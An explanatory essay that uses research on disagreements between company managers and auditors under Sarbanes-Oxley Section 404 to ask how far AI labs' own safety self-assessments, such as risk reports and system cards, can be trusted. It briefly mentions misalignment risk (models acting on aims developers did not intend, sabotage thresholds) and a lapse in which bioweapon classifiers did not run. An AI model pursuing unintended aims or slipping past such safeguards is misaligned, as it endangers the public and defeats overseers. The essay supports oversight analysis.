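# What disagreements between company managers and auditors about internal controls imply for trusting AI labs' own safety assessments

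## Who assesses controls at a public company and at an AI lab

A control is a procedure or safeguard meant to prevent or catch a specific kind of failure. US public companies use controls to keep errors and fraud out of their accounts, and their managers must state publicly every year whether those controls work. At many companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the same controls, and sometimes the auditor disagrees with the managers. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have started to publish similar judgments about how much risk their own models pose and whether their safeguards are enough. Since 2025 outsiders have reviewed a few of these self-assessments. Researchers have studied how managers and auditors assess controls for about twenty years, and their findings may help readers decide how far to trust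 a lab's assessment of its own safety.

### A second signature and a weapons filter

An ordinary financial control requires a second person to approve any large payment, so that a clerk who invents a supplier cannot pay the fake invoice alone. Such a control can fail in design, if the company never set it up properly, or in operation, if the rule is sound but staff skip it on busy days. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives lapses in dual authorisation of significant payments as an example of a failure in operation.

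A comparable control at an AI lab is a classifier, a machine-learning model that scores the traffic between users and the main model so that the lab can block requests for help with dangerous projects such as biological weapons. Plans from October 2024 on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describe classifiers that score both the user's input and the main model's answer. The answer's score updates while the model is producing it, so the system can act before the answer is finished. Classifiers can also fail in operation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on 133 million chats between contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026.

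### Sections 404(a) and 404(b)

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to keep its published accounts free of material error. An error is material if it is big enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion, called the management assessment. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the same controls and publish a separate opinion, called the auditor attestation. An auditor who concludes that the controls are ineffective gives an adverse opinion.

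Auditors of public companies assess internal controls under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees them. They must use the same framework as the company's managers and judge the controls as of the same date, normally the last day of the financial year. Most companies use the framework of COSO, a committee of US accounting and finance associations. Because managers and auditors share a framework and a date, their disagreements are about what the controls are doing or how serious a fault is.

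Some rules keep the two judgments separate. Managers must confirm in writing that they did not use the auditor's tests to reach their own conclusion, and that they have told the auditor about every deficiency they found. If the company restricts what the auditor can examine, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. But before issuing the opinion, the auditor must report any serious weakness in writing to management and to the board's audit committee. Managers can therefore learn of the auditor's findings in time to change their own conclusion, and a disagreement that appears in the annual report has usually persisted after that exchange.

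Because both assessments apply to a single date, managers who discover a broken control in June have time to replace it. If the replacement has run for long enough by December, the auditor can test only the new control. Both parties can then call the controls effective at year-end, even though they were ineffective for half the year.

Many public companies need only the management assessment. Section 404(b) does not apply to "non-accelerated filers", broadly those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) under $75 million, or with revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million. It also exempts "emerging growth companies", which have revenue below $1.235 billion and listed within roughly the past five years. *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, cites an SEC estimate that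 non-accelerated filers alone make up 51.9% of registrants.

In 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, proposed widening the exemption, but it had not adopted the change by the end of October. Only "large accelerated filers" would still need an auditor's attestation, and the minimum float for that class would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). A company would also need 60 months of public reporting to enter that class, up from 12, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*.

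In a comment letter to the SEC, the law professor Georgiev (2026) estimated that the change would affect about 1,600 companies, or 58% of those that now provide an attestation. Some are very large. GE Vernova, with a float of $144 billion, would be exempt for a time only because it has reported in its own name for less than 60 months. The SEC argues that lower compliance costs would bring more companies to the stock market, and that the companies still under the full regime would hold the vast majority of market value. Georgiev calls the evidence on costs mixed at best.

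One AI lab, Anthropic, is about to enter this system. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it sells shares to the public, and identified itself as a non-accelerated filer. Under the present rules, a company with a float above $700 million would lose that status after about a year of reporting, but under the proposal it could keep it for five years. Either way, the auditor's attestation would cover Anthropic's accounts and not the weapons classifiers.

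### Deficiencies, significant deficiencies and material weaknesses

Accountants sort faults in controls into three grades of severity. The least severe is a control deficiency, which means that the design or operation of a control leaves staff unable to prevent or catch misstatements promptly in the normal course of their work.

AS 2201, as quoted by the audit software vendor Fieldguide, defines a significant deficiency as less severe than a material weakness but "important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee the company's financial reporting. The SEC's *Definition of the Term Significant Deficiency* (2007) quotes an earlier PCAOB proposal that used a standalone test, a reasonable possibility of a "significant" misstatement. The current definition is comparative, so an assessor must decide that a fault is not a material weakness before classifying it as a significant deficiency.

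A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The PCAOB considers a possibility reasonable if accounting rules class the event as "reasonably possible" or "probable", meaning the chance is more than remote, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a percentage.

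Suppose a company finds that for three months its payment system let the same person enter and approve invoices, and that $40 million was paid out that way. Nobody stole anything, but that does not make the lapse less severe. Under AS 2201, severity depends on how likely the controls were to miss an error and how large the error could have been, and here $40 million was exposed. Another control, such as a monthly check of every payment against a delivery note, might make up for the lapse, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Small faults around the same account can also add up to a material weakness.

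One material weakness makes the controls ineffective, however well everything else works. Managers and the auditor can therefore agree on every fact about those invoices and still publish opposite conclusions, because the managers call the fault a significant deficiency and the auditor calls it a material weakness. An auditor who gives a clean opinion may still have found less severe faults. Auditors do not have to search for these, but they report any they find to management and, if significant, to the audit committee.

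The PCAOB oversees auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors pick individual audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Investors who doubt a company's managers can look to the auditor's opinion, and if they doubt the auditor too, they at least have its inspection record.

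### The documents and reviewers at AI labs

AI labs have a looser set of arrangements, much of it voluntary. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. According to Anthropic, as reported in the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly comparable frameworks within months, and laws in California and New York have since incorporated parts of the idea.

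A lab's safety framework sets thresholds, which are the model capabilities the lab considers dangerous enough to call for extra safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For models that reach it, Anthropic plans classifiers, access controls for trusted users and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. Other thresholds concern models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them or automate AI research.

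Anthropic's criteria leave more to judgment than an accountant's do. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the harm will not follow, but it concedes that developers may hold very different views of what good risk assessment is. It treats this as a standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it in every case if other developers do not. Anthropic also rewrote the policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July, including a revision to one weapons threshold in May. Each change may have had good reasons, since the technology is changing too, but a lab that writes its own criteria has a freedom that managers under Section 404 lack.

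Labs report against these frameworks in two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the lab tested it and the results. In a risk report, the lab argues, for each threat, how large the risk from its models is with its safeguards in place. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. It also occasionally publishes standalone reports in between, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

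The risk report is the closer equivalent of management's assessment. It has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, much as the accounts have a year-end. But it reaches its conclusion very differently. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company has considered the right threats. The result is a level of risk, which Anthropic rated "low" in August, up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web reported. No single fault changes the result from effective to ineffective, and readers have to judge for themselves how much one broken safeguard should change the rating.

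At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) approve it. For the 2025 pilot report, an internal Stress-Testing Team also read the unredacted text and commented on the redactions. Such teams resemble a company's internal auditors. Under AS 2201, the outside auditor may use internal auditors' work only to the extent that they are competent and objective, and must do more of the testing itself as the risk rises.

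At an AI lab, outside evaluators have roughly the auditor's role. The best known are METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews labs' claims about them, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. A trust with a role in the company's governance can ask for a review at other times. Evaluators' access to information varies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one review of the February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic writes of outside review that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of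 practice".

| | Public company | AI lab (Anthropic as the example) |
|---|---|---|
| Who asserts | Managers, under Section 404(a) | The lab, with sign-off by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Against what criteria | A recognised framework, usually COSO's; one material weakness means "ineffective" | The lab's own framework, which it can amend; the result is a level of risk |
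| Who checks | An independent auditor, unless the company is exempt; the PCAOB inspects the auditor | Internal reviewers, and outside evaluators for some reports |
| What the public can read | The managers' conclusion and, where the law requires one, the auditor's | System cards, risk reports with redactions, some outside reviews |

### Detection, severity and support gaps

An outsider can disagree with a self-assessment in several ways, some of which reflect worse on whoever made it than others. One is a detection gap, in which one party finds a problem that the other did not. For example, an auditor samples payments and finds missing approvals that the managers' own tests overlooked, or an outside tester gets bioweapons advice past a classifier that the lab believed was sound. The managers or the lab did not look hard enough or looked in the wrong place, but they may have been entirely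 honest.

In a severity gap, both parties know of the problem but disagree about how serious it is, as in the dispute over the $40 million of invoices. More searching would not settle that dispute, because both parties already know the facts. The judgment of the people rating the problem is in doubt, since they may have reasons to prefer the milder rating.

In a support gap, the outsider accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate. Until 2007, auditors of public companies gave opinions on both the controls and management's assessment of them. Now they test the controls and give an opinion only on those, so the opinion seldom mentions when managers reached the right conclusion through inadequate work. Reviewers of an AI lab's risk report, by contrast, mostly start from the lab's argument. Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information and how strong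 its reasoning is, and separately whether they disagree with its key claims.

Which of these gaps an outsider can find depends on what they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on the lab's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can challenge a rating or ask for better evidence, but they have little chance of finding a failure that the lab itself missed. If they find no detection gap, that is weak evidence that none exists.

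## How often managers and auditors disagree about controls

In annual reports, managers and auditors almost never disagree about controls. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), an SEC proposal that would exempt more companies from the auditor's attestation, describes a staff search of Audit Analytics, a commercial database of company filings. The staff looked at every company and year for which the database held both the managers' and the auditor's opinions, and noted only two disagreements. For scale, Audit Analytics, in *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023), counted 257 adverse opinions for fiscal 2022, or 7.6% of the total, which implies about 3,400 attestations in that year alone.

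Managers and auditors agree largely because the rules require them to tell each other about the weaknesses they find before the auditor gives an opinion. Managers who then refuse to mention a material weakness gain little, because the auditor has to disclose the omission in the published opinion and notify the audit committee in writing. SEC staff also used the last amended version of each report, so a company that first called its controls effective and later corrected itself counts as agreeing with its auditor.

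Published reports therefore contain the assessments managers sign after learning the auditor's view. To judge an AI lab's unreviewed self-assessment, a reader needs to know what managers conclude when nobody has corrected them, which researchers have had to measure indirectly.

### Evidence from audit firms' files

The most direct evidence comes from audit firms' private files, which record who found each deficiency and how the company and the auditor each rated its severity before anything was published. Bedard and Graham (2011) used such files in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*. They found that auditors had detected about three-fourths of the deficiencies that companies had not yet fixed, and that companies often underestimated how severe a deficiency was. The companies' published reports would not have shown who detected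 a deficiency or that the two sides had rated it differently.

Three-fourths is the auditors' share of the deficiencies that somebody found, not the share of all deficiencies that they caught. Suppose the files list 100 unfixed deficiencies, and the auditor found 75 of them. If both sides missed another 100, the auditor caught 75 out of 200, or 38%. Nobody can tell from the files how many deficiencies both sides missed.

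The figure is also a little unfair to managers. It leaves out the deficiencies that they found and repaired during the year, which may be the ones they were best at finding. And managers who expect an auditor to test the same controls may not search as hard as they would alone. Still, auditors who tested the controls themselves added a great deal to what managers had found, and they often thought managers' ratings too mild. (Why managers rate their own controls more favourably is the subject of the next section.)

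### What happened when audits began

If managers overlook or play down control weaknesses, companies should disclose more of them once an auditor starts testing. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, checked this at small US public companies between 2003 and 2008. Section 404 required companies above the $75 million threshold to have a control audit from late 2004. It required nothing of those below the threshold until December 2007, when their managers had to start publishing assessments, though no auditor had to attest to them.

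Companies undergoing their first control audit disclosed material weaknesses at a substantially higher rate than before. Disclosures rose by a similar amount at the exempt companies when their managers published a formal assessment for the first time, so the increase at audited companies does not by itself prove that auditors brought out faults that managers had missed or kept quiet about.

The two routes differed far more in cost. Audit fees more than doubled in 2004 for companies having their first control audit and stayed high, while fees at exempt companies grew about 10% a year. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that for small companies, a management report plus the ordinary audit of the accounts may be a cost-effective alternative to the full control audit.

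Many managers seem to have stayed silent because nobody had ever required them to look systematically and publish the result. That is good news for self-assessment, but a similar rise in disclosures does not mean that managers caught a similar share of the weaknesses. The exempt companies were smaller, and small companies tend to have weaker controls, so their managers may have had more to find.

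Second, the exempt companies still had outside auditors for their accounts. When an auditor corrects a large error in the accounts, managers in effect learn that a control has failed. Kinney and Shepardson suggest that tracing the causes of known accounting mistakes could reveal many material weaknesses even without a management report. An AI lab that writes a risk report with no outside review lacks this check.

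### Weaknesses that surface only at year-end

Quarterly certifications also record what managers believed about controls earlier in the year. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each quarterly report. The certification covers the company's "disclosure controls", which overlap substantially with its controls over financial reporting, and any material change in the financial reporting controls. Auditors do not attest to these certifications. Researchers call it a "surprise" when the annual report discloses a material weakness that the quarterly reports gave no sign of.

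From the first year of control audits, companies often gave no warning before receiving an adverse opinion. Hermanson and Ye studied 451 companies that received adverse opinions that year and found that only 27% had given any warning in their quarterly reports, according to *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures* (Belina, 2018). A later study by Munsif, Raghunandan and Rama found that the share that had given warning was 43% in 2007 and 41% in 2008. Among companies without an auditor's attestation, it was 20% in 2007, the first year of management reports, and 56% in 2008.

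Belina extended the count to 2016, using 36,627 annual reports. To avoid counting old problems again, he left out companies that had reported a material weakness in either of the previous two years.

| 2004–2016 | With auditor attestation | Without auditor attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports studied | 29,134 | 7,493 |
| Reports disclosing a material weakness | 1,146 (3.9%) | 744 (9.9%) |
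| Of those, with no warning in the quarterly reports | 893 (78%) | 575 (77%) |

Belina points out that after more than a decade of practice, managers' inexperience no longer explains such numbers. Companies without an auditor's attestation of their controls had practically the same rate of surprises as companies with one, so the control audit can't be the main reason that managers report effective controls for three quarters and then a weakness at year-end. Much of the difference probably comes from the year-end work that both groups of companies do, which includes a full management assessment and an outside audit of the accounts.

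A finding from Belina on companies without an attestation supports this. Surprise weaknesses were more likely than weaknesses that managers had mentioned in advance to involve large or numerous adjustments to the accounts by the auditor or at year-end. At least some of the surprised managers learned that a control had failed because someone else had corrected their figures. The weaknesses mentioned in advance were more often broad, slow-moving problems, such as problems with computer systems.

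When a material weakness is first reported at year-end, managers have not always overlooked it earlier. A control can break in the last quarter, and managers do not test every control every quarter. Some weaknesses reported earlier are also fixed in time. Among the companies with an attestation, 578 had reported a weakness during the year, and 325 of them had a clean report by year-end. But a quarterly report that lists no weaknesses is poor evidence that controls are working, since most companies that ended the year with a new material weakness had not reported one in earlier quarters.

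### What undisclosed weaknesses cost

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that small companies exempt from control audits saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They compared these savings with two costs of managers wrongly reporting that their controls were effective, which were $719 million in lower operating performance and a delayed $935 million fall in market value.

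No auditor has tested an exempt company's controls and contradicted its managers, so Ge and colleagues had to infer which companies misreported. They then estimated two costs of the misreporting. A company that does not admit a weakness is less likely to repair it, and it forgoes the better performance that a repair would bring. Investors who do not know about the weakness also overpay for the shares until it is revealed. Both estimates depend on having identified the right companies, so they are much less certain than the estimate of what exempt companies save in audit fees. Ge and colleagues could estimate those savings by comparing similar companies with and without the audit, and the SEC reports that they put the extra fee at $73,165 a year on average.

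Adding the two costs together would overstate the harm, because a large part of the $935 million moved from one group of investors to another. When a share price falls two years late, investors who sold in the meantime received too much and those who bought paid too much. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and it alone is nearly twice the savings in fees.

Every exempt company saved money, but the costs fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported. An investor who holds one exempt company will therefore probably gain from the exemption but may occasionally lose a lot. Investors lose money whether managers missed a weakness or knew about it and kept quiet, and the estimate does not depend on which happened.

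### Evidence that the audit adds little

Other researchers have looked for damage from exemptions and not found it. In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue under $100 million from the control audit. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019), a working paper last revised in November 2024, compares companies under the threshold with companies just over it. The method subtracts the change at companies that still needed the control audit from the change at the newly exempt ones, so that anything affecting both groups cancels out.

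They found no evidence that the exempt companies later reported more material weaknesses or misstated their accounts more often. The exempt companies also didn't show more abnormal accruals, which are accounting entries out of line with the underlying business and sometimes a sign of manipulated profits. Few of them kept paying for the control audit. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of all exempt companies obtained one voluntarily in 2024.

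The material-weakness result is the least persuasive because managers themselves report the weaknesses. If controls deteriorated after the exemption, the number of reported weaknesses should rise, but it should fall if managers became worse at finding weaknesses or more reluctant to admit them. These effects could cancel out, so the total could stay the same even as the reports became less reliable. The results for misstatements and accruals are better evidence because they do not depend on what managers say about controls.

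It's also unclear how far the finding extends beyond these companies. Many companies with very low revenue have simple accounts. The SEC cites research on newly listed biotech companies, which restated their accounts less often than comparable companies with an attestation, perhaps because they had no product revenue and simple accounting systems. Auditors had also recently audited the newly exempt companies' controls, and the SEC expects the effects of any exemption to be gradual.

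An earlier comparison also favours management reports. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) covers companies with market values under $150 million, some of them exempt from control audits. Once managers at the exempt companies had to publish assessments, material misstatements became less likely there, and the drop was significantly larger than at the companies with control audits. But the companies with control audits had started them about three years earlier and may already have made the easy improvements. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a compulsory self-assessment is better than no assessment than that it works as well as an audit.

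Restatements provide a rougher check. A company that finds a material error in its published accounts must correct and reissue them. Excluding emerging growth companies, 5.4% of non-accelerated filers did so over fiscal 2021–2023, compared with 4.8% of accelerated filers, the middle size group, which generally does need an attestation. The difference is small, given that managers of non-accelerated filers report ineffective controls far more often. But a restatement happens only after somebody notices the error, and the non-accelerated group again includes many companies with little or no revenue.

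However, a 2011 study by SEC staff supported having auditors test companies' controls. Congress had already permanently exempted about 60% of reporting companies from these tests, and the staff advised against any further exemptions. According to *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float* (Posner, 2011), a summary for the law firm Cooley, the staff saw "strong evidence" that the auditor's role made control disclosures and financial reporting more reliable. They also concluded that auditors' tests generally led to the disclosure of deficiencies that managers had not disclosed before.

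Fifteen years later, the SEC quotes that conclusion in a proposal to exempt many more companies. It warns that most of the research dates from the early years of Section 404 and that auditing has changed since. Auditors must now consider a company's controls when planning an ordinary audit of its accounts, so a separate opinion on the controls may add less than it used to. The SEC also argues that the companies it wants to exempt are larger and better established than those in the earlier studies and have less to gain from an auditor's tests. It concedes in a footnote that their controls may be stronger partly because auditors have been testing them.

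Bedard and Graham show that auditors find faults managers missed and rate faults more severely. McCallen and colleagues show that one group of simple companies could drop the control audit without visible damage to their accounts over the next few years. Both findings can be true if many of the extra faults were harmless or if the ordinary audit caught the errors that mattered. The evidence that auditors help is therefore stronger for identifying faults in controls than for preventing errors in the accounts.

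If the SEC adopts its proposal, researchers will be able to repeat the test on much larger companies. The SEC was still hearing arguments in November 2026, when its *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) recorded another staff meeting with an interested group.

### A misleading pair of percentages

One pair of figures seems to show that managers judge controls more harshly than auditors do. Audit Analytics reported in *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) that 55.2% of companies publishing their first management-only report for fiscal 2021 disclosed ineffective controls, while 28.4% of companies receiving their first auditor attestation had ineffective controls.

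The companies in the two groups are very different. First management-only reports typically come from small, newly listed companies with few accountants, while first attestations typically come from companies that have outgrown the exemption or used up their five years as emerging growth companies. Managers in the second group have often published their own assessments for several years, knowing that an auditor would eventually examine the controls, and have had time to fix the problems they found.

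An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 60 out of 100 small newcomers have a material weakness, and managers at 50 of them admit it. Among 100 larger companies, 30 have one, and auditors report it at 28. The rates of adverse reports are then 50% for managers and 28% for auditors, close to the real figures. Yet the managers missed or hid one weakness in six, while the auditors missed one in fifteen.

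Fiscal 2021 was also unusual because many of the newcomers were special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shells that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. In April 2021 SEC staff issued guidance on how SPACs should account for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and a wave of restatements followed. A great many SPACs then had to admit that their controls had failed, however candid their managers were.

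The following year's edition from Audit Analytics gives somewhat different figures for fiscal 2021: 61.9% for first management-only reports and 29.6% for first attestations. For fiscal 2022, they were 41.8% and 28.0%. The managers' figure fell by about 20 percentage points in a year, while the auditors' fell by 1.6. Managers are unlikely to have become that much less honest in a year, and a change in the companies and their accounting problems is a far better explanation.

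A researcher could learn about managers' candour from such numbers only by following the same companies and comparing the managers' last report before the audit requirement began with the auditor's first opinion. When both report on the same company in the same year, their reports differ little, for the procedural reasons above. Audit Analytics describes the differences as "negligible".

### The latest yearly rates

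The same caution applies to the yearly rates of ineffective controls. These come from managers' own reports, and they vary enormously with the size of the company. The SEC's figures cover four recent years:

| Managers reporting ineffective controls | Large accelerated filers | Accelerated filers | Non-accelerated filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | 3.9% | 12.1% | 43.7% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 5.6% | 18.2% | 40.9% |
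| Fiscal 2023 | 6.5% | 17.8% | 43.0% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 4.5% | 14.2% | 39.5% |

Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, the newest edition of the Audit Analytics review, puts the rate of adverse reports for fiscal 2025 at 3.8% for large accelerated filers and 37.3% for non-accelerated filers. The overall rate fell for a second year running, but Ideagen attributes about a third of the recent decline to the disappearance of SPACs, and few of the remaining companies had repaired their controls.

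The low rates at large companies partly reflect the audit itself. Managers who expect an audit may strengthen their controls beforehand, or fix what the auditor finds before year-end. The SEC says that its percentages may therefore understate how many of these companies would have had a material weakness without the auditor. The 3.8% doesn't show that managers of large companies can safely assess themselves, because those managers have never worked without an auditor checking them.

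The share of auditors' reports that were adverse was 15.8% in fiscal 2004, the first year of the requirement, fell to 3.5% by 2010 and rose to 7.6% by 2022. For management-only reports, the share rose from 26.0% in 2007 to 39.9% in 2022. Neither series measures how often managers are wrong, because both reflect the effort put into testing the controls as well as their true state.

Managers at the smallest companies often admit to the same problem year after year. Of the non-accelerated filers that reported ineffective controls in fiscal 2024, 69.1% had done so for four years in a row, compared with 11.1% of the large accelerated filers. By fiscal 2025, repeat reports made up 76% of all adverse management reports, the highest share in Ideagen's twenty-year series. Managers cited a shortage of trained accounting staff in 83.6% of the adverse reports. Reporting that shortage every year may cost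 a small company less than hiring another accountant.

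## Why managers rate their controls more favourably

Managers may rate a control more favourably than the auditor does because they tested it less thoroughly, interpret the same facts differently, want a good result, or know something the auditor doesn't. More testing would close only some of these gaps, so it helps to consider the causes separately. Managers can also influence the auditor, which makes the two ratings closer than they would be if each side worked independently.

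### Describing a control and testing it

The easiest way to assess a control is to ask the people who run it. The PCAOB ranks this as the weakest kind of test, and auditors are not allowed to conclude from it alone that a control works. Watching someone operate the control gives better evidence, and inspecting the paperwork gives better evidence still. Re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results, gives the best. To check that two people approve every large payment, a manager might ask the finance team, while an auditor might pick out some payments and look for both signatures.

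Since 2007, the finance chiefs of listed Italian companies have had to attest that their controls work, but no auditor has to confirm this. Mazza and Azzali, in *The Severity of Internal Controls Deficiencies*, obtained private data from managers about how companies tested their controls. The companies mainly inspected documents from 2007 to 2009, then mainly observed staff at work from 2010 to 2012. Mazza and Azzali count this change as an improvement, although the PCAOB ranks observation below inspection. Few companies tested whether their IT controls and company-wide controls worked in practice.

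We can't tell from the Italian data how many faults the companies missed. There is better evidence that effort matters from auditors whose own work was criticised. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when PCAOB inspectors reported more faults in control audits, auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions. The extra opinions went to companies that warranted them, so the auditors had not simply become more cautious.

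Whoever tests a control more will also usually rate it more harshly because, as the PCAOB notes, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. For example, a batch of missing signatures can be enough to show that a control is failing, but some doubt remains even when every signature in the batch is good.

This cause should be weaker at an AI lab and may even work in the opposite direction. Labs can test their own models at length, while an outside reviewer who only reads the lab's report relies on something close to what the people who run the controls say about them.

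### Faults that have not yet caused an error

An auditor who rates a deficiency has to predict errors that may never happen. Under the PCAOB's rules, the rating doesn't depend on whether the deficiency has already caused an error, but in practice it seems to. *The Role of Behavioral Mind-Sets on Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Brown, 2013) describes research by Asare, Majoor and Wright in which auditors rated a deficiency more severely if it had already led to an immaterial misstatement. Without such a misstatement, managers can more easily argue for a less severe rating.

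Managers have more room for judgment about how likely an error is than about how large it would be. Accountants commonly treat an error below 4% of pretax income as immaterial and one above 5% as material, according to Gooden-Sanderson (2014), in *The internal audit function as an auditor persuasion tactic*. They have no such rule for when the chance of an error stops being "remote", which is the point at which a potential material error becomes a material weakness. She cites a 1989 study in which auditors put that point at 16% on average, with the middle half of their answers between about 10% and 25%. In 2004, nine large accounting firms published a joint framework for rating deficiencies, but the PCAOB did not endorse it, according to IAS Plus' *Framework for evaluating internal control deficiencies* (2004).

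Suppose a manufacturer earns $200 million a year before tax. Its salespeople sometimes change the standard contract to give a customer a discount without telling the accounts department, which then records the full price. (The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which auditors used to follow, also used unreviewed changes to sales contracts as an example.) Managers and the auditor agree that the missing discounts could overstate profit by $12 million, but they disagree about how likely the company's other checks are to miss an error of that size.

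| | Managers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Possible error | $12 million, 6% of pretax income | $12 million, 6% of pretax income |
| Is that material? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that the controls miss it | 10% | 25% |
| Is that more than remote? | No | Yes |
| Rating | Significant deficiency | Material weakness |
| Conclusion on the company's controls | Effective, if nothing worse turns up | Ineffective |

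The whole difference comes from the likelihood estimate. If the managers raised their estimate from 10% to 25%, they would have to report a material weakness too. The two sides could also agree on 15% and still publish opposite conclusions, if the managers thought "remote" ended at 20% and the auditor thought it ended at 10%.

The two sides could also disagree about whether the error is large enough to be material. Suppose both put the chance of missing the error at 70%, but the possible error is $9 million, or 4.5% of pretax income. The rating then depends on whether they set the materiality threshold at 4% or 5%.

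Gooden-Sanderson tested whether managers are more likely to challenge an auditor when the likelihood of an error is borderline or when its size is. She asked accounting professionals to play a chief financial officer whose auditor had called a similar problem with discounts a material weakness. In one version, the size of the possible error was clear (6% of pretax income) but its likelihood was borderline (25%). In the other, the likelihood was clear (70%) but the size was borderline (4.5%). She analysed the 82 participants who remembered the details of their case correctly. On a seven-point scale, they rated their chance of challenging the auditor at 5.53 when the likelihood was borderline and 4.68 when the size was. The difference is less than a point, and nobody's job was at stake, but it fits the idea that people argue most where they have no agreed standard.

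This cause should be strongest at AI labs. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a safeguard would fail to stop one, and labs have no rule of thumb like 5% of pretax income for judging how serious a lapse is. Even when a lapse is known, as when contractor chats ran without Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, people still argue about what could have happened.

### What an adverse report costs

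Managers have good reasons to want the milder rating. In *The influence of the auditor's report on investors' evaluations*, Waller Shelton and Whittington (2008) found that investment analysts judged a company riskier and its controls weaker when the auditor had given an adverse opinion, though the effect on whether they would recommend the shares was only marginally significant. Executives may also risk losing their jobs, since companies often replace their chief financial officers within six months of reporting a material weakness (Wolfe, Mauldin and Diaz, 2009, *Management Persuasion Tactics*).

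Managers also have a reason to dispute less severe faults. Brown points out that if they persuade the auditor that a problem falls below a significant deficiency, the auditor no longer has to alert the audit committee.

It is harder to show that these incentives distort managers' ratings. Brown reports from Bedard and Graham's audit files that managers had at first given a milder rating to 71.4% of the problems eventually classified as material weaknesses, and he considers this consistent with self-interest. But material weakness is the most severe grade, so even honest managers who disagreed with that rating could only have chosen a milder one. The figure therefore shows that disagreement was common, but it is much weaker evidence of the cause.

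Working for a company doesn't by itself make someone lenient about its controls. Gooden-Sanderson cites research by Stefaniak and colleagues in which internal auditors, who are employees, judged their company's control deficiencies less leniently than external auditors did. The pressure to rate controls favourably may fall mostly on people who would be blamed for a bad report.

A lab has at least as much reason as a company's managers to prefer a mild rating, because a severe one could mean delaying a model or paying for more safeguards. People outside the lab would also bear much of the harm if the rating were wrong, whereas a company's shareholders bear most of the losses when its managers misreport their controls.

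### How managers' ratings sway auditors

Managers often assess their controls before the auditor does, to leave time to fix faults before year-end. The auditor may therefore know their rating before forming a view. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, tested how knowing management's rating affects an auditor's first assessment of a control problem. They expected auditors to show what psychologists call the "curse of knowledge", the inability to ignore information one already has.

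Earley and colleagues found that knowing how severe managers considered a problem influenced how severe auditors considered it. The participants were senior auditors, according to Brown. Earley and colleagues designed the experiment to distinguish auditors who deliberately used the managers' rating as evidence from those it swayed unintentionally, and they concluded that the effect was unintentional. They then asked auditors to assess the likelihood and possible size of an error and write down both judgments, which reduced the managers' influence.

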